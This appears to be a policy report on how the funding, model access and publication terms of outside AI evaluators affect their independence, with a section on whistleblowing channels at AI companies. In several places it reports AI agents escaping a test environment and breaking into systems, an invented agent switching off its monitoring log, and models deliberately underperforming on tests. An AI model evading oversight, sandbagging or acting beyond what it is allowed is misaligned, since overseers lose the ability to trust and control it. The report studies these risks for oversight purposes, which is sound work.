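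Short and colleagues also found that inspectors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, which supports the worry that people go easier on those they know. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, which is a bigger difference than the one between payers. An evaluator that refuses fees and then can't afford to train its staff might miss more problems than its independence helps it report.

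### What AI evaluators accept from developers

AI evaluators have quite different funding policies. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

Apollo Research says it charges market rates because AI evaluation should grow into an established industry like others. It won't accept pay that depends on what it finds, or grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates on top of the contract fee. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on that company's evaluation.

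SecureBio falls between the two. It asks for enough to cover its costs on some projects with for-profit companies and takes no payment on others. Every public report discloses which arrangement applied. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the results. It counts free or subsidised use of its models as payment. By that definition, METR is partly paid in kind, because it uses a lot of free model access. However, this payment is hard to separate from the access an evaluator needs to do its job.

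The promise that pay won't depend on results is useful because it rules out paying directly for favorable findings. But it covers only the current contract, so the developer can still choose someone else next time without giving a reason. The hypothetical evaluator that lost two contracts would have had this promise, and the advisers who received a fixed $9 in effect had it too.

The developer also influences what gets tested by choosing who does the testing. A company could hire an excellent biology evaluator but nobody who would notice an agent switching off its log. The biology report might be thorough and frank, but if an agent did switch off its log, the evaluation would miss it.

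Longer contracts would make evaluators less worried about losing repeat business. If a developer hired an evaluator in advance for its next eight releases, and could cancel only for a breach of contract, the evaluator could report frankly on the first seven without putting the next fee at risk. It would feel pressure to please the developer mainly near the end, when renewal came up. The developer would give up some flexibility and might be stuck with an evaluator that turned out to be incompetent.

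Readers would also benefit from knowing how much each evaluator depends on each developer for income. Duflo and colleagues cite research that found a larger gap between the credit ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one company has more to lose than one that earns 5%. SecureBio discloses whether a developer funded a particular assessment, but readers would also want to know what share of SecureBio's income that funding represents.

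No one has compared the reports of paid and unpaid AI evaluators, but the public cases don't suggest that paid evaluators are more lenient. Apollo, which charges for its evaluations, advised Anthropic against deploying the Claude Opus 4 snapshot, while METR, which doesn't charge, has usually agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. This is not a fair comparison, because they were answering different questions about different models, but Apollo's advice does show that a paid evaluator can tell a client something unwelcome.

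### The case for charging

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so it can be argued that they should bear most of the cost of evaluating them. The paper distinguishes this from having the companies conduct the evaluations, which creates a conflict of interest. It also warns that outside evaluators may produce favourable results if they depend on continued demand from the companies they assess.

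Free or cheap evaluation can also be bad. In Gujarat, plants paid so little that auditors could not have done the work properly, and the researchers had to nearly double the usual fee so that auditors could afford to measure honestly. An AI evaluator that relies on donations faces a similar limit if developers release models faster than its donations grow. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for the number of assessments that governments and the public want.

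Donors have interests too. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign to write evaluations into law. Opponents can portray this as a network lobbying for its own income. He also thinks evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic results, because the media and developers pay more attention to them.

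Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings to dull ones. If so, an evaluator funded by donations might be biased in the opposite direction from one funded by fees. It could be more willing to report unwelcome findings, but it would exaggerate some of them, which would give developers a reason to stop listening. Leicht would prefer for-profit evaluators with less attachment to a cause, hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business. Developers would then no longer choose their evaluators.

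Overall, the arguments against developers paying their evaluators are mostly arguments against letting developers choose them. An evaluator has much less reason to please a developer that pays it but can't replace it. A donor that could withdraw its funding next year may create nearly as much pressure as a fee-paying developer, but the pressure is to please the donor.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Leading AI companies would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

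An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for evaluators, such as a record of competent testing and good security, and approve the methods they could use. Evaluators could work on the same company only for a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

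This would directly address shopping for a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator would no longer need a particular developer to like it. The Gujarat trial provides some support, because assigned auditors and central pay were both part of a package that worked, but it differed in important ways. The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's pool, so the polluters had no contributions to withhold. The regulator told plants by letter that the new rules applied to them, and the law already allowed it to close plants that failed to submit an audit, though about 30% still submitted none. The package also included back-checks and pay for accuracy, which may explain much of its success but are not among the features Koivula and Tlaie describe.

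If contributions are voluntary, the fund could come under the same pressure as an evaluator that wants repeat business. If it assigned an evaluator that embarrassed one of its largest contributors, that contributor could leave or hint that it might, and the fund's managers might then favour evaluators that contributors would accept. The proposal also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to bring the founders together and supply the first money. A compulsory levy would be safer, since no developer could threaten to stop paying it.

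The small number of evaluators is another difficulty. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, which was enough for random assignment. If only two organisations can competently test a model's biological abilities, developers will know in advance roughly whom they will get, and the fund can hardly drop either. Steady funding might attract new evaluators, but that would take years.

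Frequent reassignment would also lose much of what evaluators learn about each developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning about a client takes a lot of work. AI evaluation is probably one of them, because an evaluator has to understand the developer's tools and internal systems before it can tell a real problem from a fault in the set-up. A fund could assign each evaluator to a developer for two or three years and refuse requests to end the assignment early. This would give the evaluator time to learn without worrying about renewal.

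The fund could start small by paying for an additional evaluator on some releases that it picks at random, while developers still hire their own. If the additional evaluators regularly raised problems that the developers' evaluators had missed or played down, that would be the first direct evidence of how much having developers pay their evaluators distorts AI evaluation. Developers would still have to agree to give the additional evaluators access to their models, because the fund couldn't force them to.

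## Who controls access and publication

Even if a fund assigned evaluators and paid them well, it would still need developers to give them access. An unreleased AI model runs on its developer's own computers, so the developer decides which outsiders may use it, in what form and for how long. The developer usually also has some say over what they publish. These decisions can put pressure on evaluators whether they work for free or charge a market rate.

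### Dependence without a fee

METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies, but it can't discover or publish evidence about their unreleased models without their permission.

An evaluator may have unselfish reasons to fear losing access. Suppose an evaluator cares only about informing the public. In this example, with invented numbers, each of its reports is worth 10 points to the public, and one more harsh sentence in the current report would add 3. The evaluator thinks the sentence would reduce its chance of taking part in each of the developer's next five assessments by ten percentage points. The expected loss is 5 points (0.1 × 5 × 10), which is more than the 3 points gained, so the evaluator leaves the sentence out.

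Readers can follow this reasoning too, which weakens it. If they suspect the evaluator of dropping harsh sentences, they will trust everything it publishes less. If that reduced the value of this report and the next five by a tenth, the public would lose 6 points, which is worse than the evaluator publishing the sentence and accepting the risk. The ten percentage points are also the evaluator's own guess, and people who fear retaliation tend to overestimate it.

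In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up making three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

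OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator could share this concern even if it never expected to work with OpenAI again, because the concern is about developers in general.

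Access also affects what an evaluator finds. OpenAI says that by default it gives outside testers models intended for the public or ready for production, with deeper access when an evaluation needs it. Before releasing GPT-5, it let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests. A tester who saw only final answers might never learn why an agent had switched off its log. A developer that grants only ordinary access could therefore miss an unwelcome finding, even if it censors nothing and doesn't mean to hide anything.

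Charnock and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree on access rights before a review begins. This would make it harder for a developer to restrict access partway through or to stop an evaluator from following up a worrying result.

The secrecy that comes with access also means that fewer people inside the evaluator can object to a softened report. METR restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, so most of their colleagues would not know if those researchers had persuaded themselves to drop a finding.

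### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators that test models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, so the terms for a particular evaluator may differ. They seem to come from more than one kind of contract, because some call the evaluator a "supplier" and another mentions a "researcher".

Under the supplier's contract, confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. It also includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. By default, an evaluator could not tell readers what its contract allowed it to publish, although OpenAI has now made some of the terms public.

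The excerpts leave open who owns the results. The evaluator either keeps the right to use its work for research and publication, or OpenAI licenses that right back to it, which suggests that under some contracts the work belongs to OpenAI. In both cases the evaluator may publish only if three conditions hold:

- The use is not commercial.
- The publication discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
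- OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing.

Together, these terms nearly cancel the evaluator's right to publish. The evaluator may publish its work if doing so discloses no confidential information, but the work itself counts as confidential information, so publishing it requires OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidential information and to make sure they are accurate. Both are good reasons to let a developer read a draft. An outsider with a few days' access could easily describe the wrong version of a model or publish a detail that would help a competitor.

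But the approval clause lists neither of these reasons, nor any other grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. It also sets no deadline for an answer and does not require OpenAI to be reasonable. The second condition already covers confidential information, so the third also applies to reports that contain none. Under the published wording, OpenAI could block an accurate report because it was embarrassing, even if it contained no confidential information. Another part of the contracts could prevent this, but the excerpts OpenAI published do not include such a provision.

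OpenAI could meet both of its aims with less than full approval, since a right to remove specific passages would protect its secrets, and a right to comment on a draft and publish a reply would deal with mistakes. The best argument for full approval is that the two sides may disagree about what counts as a secret, and OpenAI could not take back a secret once it was published. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that arguments and redactions do occur, because information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

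OpenAI lists reports it has approved, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on an earlier model called o1, and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. This list can't show how many reports OpenAI refused to approve, or how many findings evaluators left out because they expected a refusal.

The contract's publication clause also counts results as confidential if they came from a "non-public model", meaning one that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's proposed publication date. For most findings, this just means waiting for the launch. But the definition includes versions and snapshots, so a finding about an early snapshot could stay confidential after OpenAI released a later version. The wording gives the least protection to publishing the most serious findings, because if one led OpenAI to cancel the launch, the model would never become public and the finding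 would stay confidential.

The excerpt that mentions a "researcher" is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality from the results of non-commercial research if they came from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, and it doesn't require written approval. Most other information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. After a two-year delay, a warning about a model from late 2024 would have been of little practical use.

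### METR's terms for its Frontier Risk Report

METR worked under even tighter restrictions in its earliest work with developers. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and has said it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Some later agreements required it to submit reports for approval.

In early 2026 METR negotiated different terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but could not have made them very hard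 to stop.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval. During that week, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, so they could no longer block a conclusion simply because they disliked it. This was a gain for METR, but the companies kept two other powers.

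The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. It said that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any notice in the text. In its general statement on redactions, METR assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it flagged in the report. That assurance is useful but weaker than a statement that nothing was redacted, because a claim can stay in the report after much of the evidence for it has been removed.

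Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any company could also leave without METR telling the public. METR wrote the private reports before that point, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten companies join a pilot on these terms and three receive worrying private reports. If two of those three leave, the public report will show a problem at one company in eight instead of three in ten, even though it contains nothing false. Readers can't learn much from a company's absence, because it may have left, declined to join or never been invited.

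METR could close this gap by naming the participants on the first day. Anthropic had accepted something similar when it let METR announce that a review was under way before Anthropic had decided whether to allow the review's publication. But some companies might refuse to join if they had to be named at the start. METR may have been right to prefer four willing companies to a stricter process with fewer, since this was a first attempt with no established template. The case for letting companies withdraw silently gets weaker each time METR repeats the exercise, because companies will know what to expect and a refusal will be more noticeable.

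METR was unusually open about how these pressures affected it. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. One result was the silent exit. METR also objected to a redaction only if the case against it was fairly strong, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

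METR left out some unflattering claims because, it said, they were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut weak and irrelevant claims from any report, so the omissions may have done no harm. But METR didn't say whether it also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies, which readers would need to know.

Readers probably lost more from the omission of comparisons. A regulator or business customer would want to know which of the four companies supervised its agents worst. A comparison would have given that company a strong reason to improve, but also a strong reason to withdraw before publication.

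METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises, and called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. It also said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. These admissions make METR's conclusions more credible, since an evaluator trying to hide its compromises would be unlikely to list them. But readers cannot tell from them what METR omitted, and other evaluators may make the same compromises without mentioning them.

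### New York's missing audits

Hiring software is a larger test of what happens when the audited party has a say in whether anyone sees the result. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online.

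The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7 (35 divided by 50). American employment lawyers often treat a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these audits as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law requires.

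The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that carry enough weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

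Nearly all the ratios in the audits that employers did publish were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never applied to it, and then post nothing. Wright and colleagues thought this discretion might explain why the published results looked so good.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, another study of the law, and found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and the companies that sell the tools. So the auditors, like AI evaluators, faced restrictions on both what they could examine and what became public.

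A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement by the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

When an AI company quietly leaves an assessment, outsiders can't tell why its results are missing, much as they can't tell why an employer has published nothing after deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool. New York's employers had a legal duty to publish, whereas the companies in METR's pilot had none. But hundreds of little-known employers can escape notice more easily than four of the world's most prominent AI companies, and journalists would probably ask why one of the four was missing from the next report.

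### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Transluce's announcement of the forum's launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

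SecureBio says it applies AEF-1 by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but SecureBio says they "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm. If it redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

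These rules match a developer's legitimate reasons for wanting to see a draft much more closely than the approval clause in OpenAI's excerpts. SecureBio also discloses which versions of a model it tested and for how long, and says publicly if it thinks its access was insufficient. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on a line in a system card.

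However, the rules bind SecureBio, not the developer. If a contract required the developer's approval to publish and the developer withheld it, SecureBio could refuse to publish a misleading version, but it couldn't publish an honest one without breaking the contract. Its strongest option would be to turn down such contracts.

A shared standard makes it easier for evaluators to reject approval clauses. One evaluator that rejects a clause may lose the work to a rival that accepts it. If every competent evaluator rejects it, the developer has to drop the clause or go without an outside evaluation. But a large consultancy that had not adopted AEF-1 could accept the clause and take the work, and the developer could defend the choice by pointing to the consultancy's size and experience.

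Other proposals focus on what evaluators should tell readers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It would let them withhold dangerous data, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that might end up in a future model's training data, but it does not list embarrassment to the developer as a reason to withhold information.

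In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard card to accompany an evaluation. It would state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. They examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context such as conflicts of interest and the level of access.

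In the invented case of the agent that switched off its log, the developer's system card mentioned only that outsiders had "assessed the model's behaviour under monitoring". An audit card would have added that the outsiders had eight working days and that the developer commented on two drafts. Readers still wouldn't have known about the log, but they would have had less reason to be reassured.

### After the incidents of July 2026

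The break-in at Hugging Face gave developers a reason to be more careful about testing, and Anthropic soon had a further reason to be careful about outsiders in particular. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three break-ins by Anthropic's own models, which the company disclosed on July 30, followed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner. Anthropic could have responded by working less with outside testers.

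There is no public evidence that either company did so. Lau and colleagues describe bills in Congress and a call from watchdog groups for an investigation, but no new limits on evaluators. Over the next few months both companies gave a few chosen evaluators more access. They may also have tightened security rules in private contracts or turned away smaller testers, neither of which would necessarily have become public.

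In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

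The two sides also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators based at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures might protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is listening. The ban could also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. If it applied to whole organisations, not just individual staff, an evaluator that fell out with its developer would lose all its access.

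By mid-October Anthropic had settled on three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

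METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

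SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic says that requiring approval for new evaluators helps them learn how its models work and helps both sides build a working relationship. That is reasonable if the company is checking that an evaluator can keep secrets. But it means that SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio. SecureBio would have less reason to worry about reporting unwelcome findings if Anthropic published the criteria for promotion and they covered only security and competence.

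OpenAI followed in November 2026 by naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticisms rest largely on what OpenAI and the evaluators announced.

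Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

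Letting the developer choose the interviewees could matter as much as giving it a veto over the report. An evaluator might write freely about what it learned from ten engineers the developer picked, but never meet an engineer who was worried.

### The terms compared

The table sets out who can stop a publication under each arrangement, what the developer can remove, and what readers would learn about it.

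| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? | What do readers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Yes; METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies | Anything covered by the non-disclosure agreement | Whatever the developer chose to permit |
| OpenAI's "supplier" excerpts, November 2025 | Yes; OpenAI must approve in writing | The excerpts state no limit | The excerpts require no notice of changes or refusals |
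| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently before approving the use of its information | Its own non-public information | Only redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier, as reported by Reuters | Yes | Anything, in effect, by withholding approval | No public commitment reported |
| Anthropic's third tier, as reported by Reuters | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined material | METR can publicly question redactions |
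| SecureBio's own rules, based on AEF-1 | No, unless a contract says otherwise | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

Terms have improved for the best-known evaluators, especially METR. But developers granted most of these improvements voluntarily, while under what Kalkar and colleagues describe as mounting public and political pressure. Evaluators could lose bargaining power again once that pressure fades. A developer that has given up its veto over one report can also decline to invite the evaluator back for the next.

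Kalkar and colleagues propose taking some of these decisions away from developers. Before testing began, the evaluator would record what it wanted to find out and what information it needed. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides couldn't agree. A separate expert panel would consider disputes about the findings. The full report would go to the developer and an oversight body, and the public would get a structured statement of the overall result, what the evaluation covered and its limitations.

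"Insufficient evidence" would also become a valid result. At present, a developer that withholds information may get a vague but harmless report. Under this rule, the evaluator would state publicly which claims it could not check because the developer had not provided the evidence. A developer with good results would then have a reason to share more. One with bad results might still prefer "insufficient evidence" to a clear failure, so the rule would work best if regulators or customers treated the two similarly.

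## Raising concerns inside AI companies

A developer's own staff don't need an invitation to see an unreleased model, and they can often read records that no outside evaluator knows about. But they report their findings to their employer, which can fire them as well as withdraw their access.

If one of the developer's engineers, rather than the outside tester, noticed that the agent had switched off its log, he would normally tell his manager. Most concerns probably go no further than the manager. An internal channel gives employees a second route when their manager has ignored the concern or is the cause of it.

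### How an internal channel works

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest public account of an AI company's internal channel for raising concerns. Employees can write to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person reporting. It can also send them questions through the line without learning their name, which is useful because a first report rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

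Software can't guarantee anonymity, because the details in a report can reveal who wrote it. If only four people worked on the test, a report that describes the three runs in detail must have come from one of them. A vaguer report would make him harder to identify, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate one that is too vague.

The compliance team then classifies the report. OpenAI uses "misconduct" to mean breaches of the law or of company policy, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies. An allegation of misconduct leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule.

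OpenAI classes a worry that a model could cause harm as an "AI safety concern". Such a concern leads only to a review, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making, or have made, the relevant decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter. If not, it can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

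The engineer's report would probably count as a safety concern. A review could help him a lot if the finding had been summarized as "no blocking issues" before the launch meeting, because the compliance team would discover that the executives had never heard about the log. It would help him much less if the executives had heard about the log and decided to launch anyway, because the team could then conclude that the process had worked. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith and after real debate, and tells them that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

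When OpenAI's compliance team finishes reviewing an engineer's concern, it tells the engineer that the review is over, but OpenAI does not promise to share the conclusions. OpenAI may contact the person 30 to 45 days after some investigations to ask about retaliation. The examples it gives of such investigations involve complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, and do not include AI safety.

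It is harder to establish whether the people who handle a report answer to the people it criticises. OpenAI's compliance team now coordinates the process. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, had criticised the legal team's heavy involvement under the previous policy. Company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits OpenAI with at least partly addressing eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI still could not tell how independent the compliance team was of lawyers, human resources and executives, and found no way for staff to appeal. In misconduct cases, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

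Anthropic's main published channel is narrower and covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX. The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern the officer's behaviour. AIWI thought that partner organisations which evaluate Anthropic's models could probably use the channel too, but wanted Anthropic to clarify this.

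Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the officer's duties include approving decisions to train or release models. An engineer who thinks a release broke the policy might therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. He could go to the president instead, but only if he realises that his complaint is about the officer. A board member with no role in releases would be a safer recipient.

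### The published policies compared

Two organisations have rated how well the large developers support staff who speak up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, scores each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether it accepts anonymous reports. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored only what companies promise in their safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage catastrophic risks.

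| Developer | What it has published | Future of Life Institute, late 2025 (out of 10) | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 10) | Stelling and colleagues, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety commitments | 4.7 | 5.7 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 | Apparently 10% or lower |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 | 25% |
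| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 | Apparently 10% or lower |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% |

The late 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and the later ones from its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

xAI does well on one rating and badly on the other because it promised in its safety framework to protect whistleblowers but never published a policy explaining how. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. OpenAI has the opposite problem. Its speak-up policy is detailed, but Stelling and colleagues marked it down because its safety framework contained no commitment against retaliation.

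The small gaps between the top three companies' scores in 2026 mean very little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it and the company received ten out of ten for it the year before. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google's score depends heavily on its own answers to a questionnaire, because outsiders can't read its full policy.

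The scores on individual points are more informative. For one of them, the Future of Life Institute checked whether companies protect staff who report that their employer deceived an evaluator or suppressed evaluation results. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored ten, and OpenAI scored two. So an engineer who reported that his employer had withheld transcripts from an outside evaluator would, at least on paper, have clearer protection at Anthropic, Google or Meta than at OpenAI.

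All five developers scored zero for measuring whether their channels work, for example by tracking how many reports are anonymous and how often people who report concerns suffer retaliation. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy, but AIWI found no details of what it measures. No outside body certifies any of the five developers' channels.

A company with a good policy can also still treat critics harshly. Meta's score more than doubled between the two ratings while the company was enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it.

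### Agreements that bind people who leave

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that included a promise not to criticise the company, known as a non-disparagement clause. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth as a result.

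After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. It kept only agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Altman's statement may well be true, but OpenAI would have had no need to take back equity if the threat alone made everyone sign. Nobody can count the people who kept concerns to themselves to protect their shares.

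In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to the rewards that regulators pay whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI published its speak-up policy that October.

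OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before its exit terms became public. A spokesperson mentioned the line to Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) in June, when current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter asking for better protection. An employee could use the line to warn the company anonymously, but the exit terms could still prevent that person, after leaving, from telling anyone else that the company had done nothing.

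OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality terms may restrict some public statements but not reports to regulators or within the company. Anthropic goes further and promises in its safety framework not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

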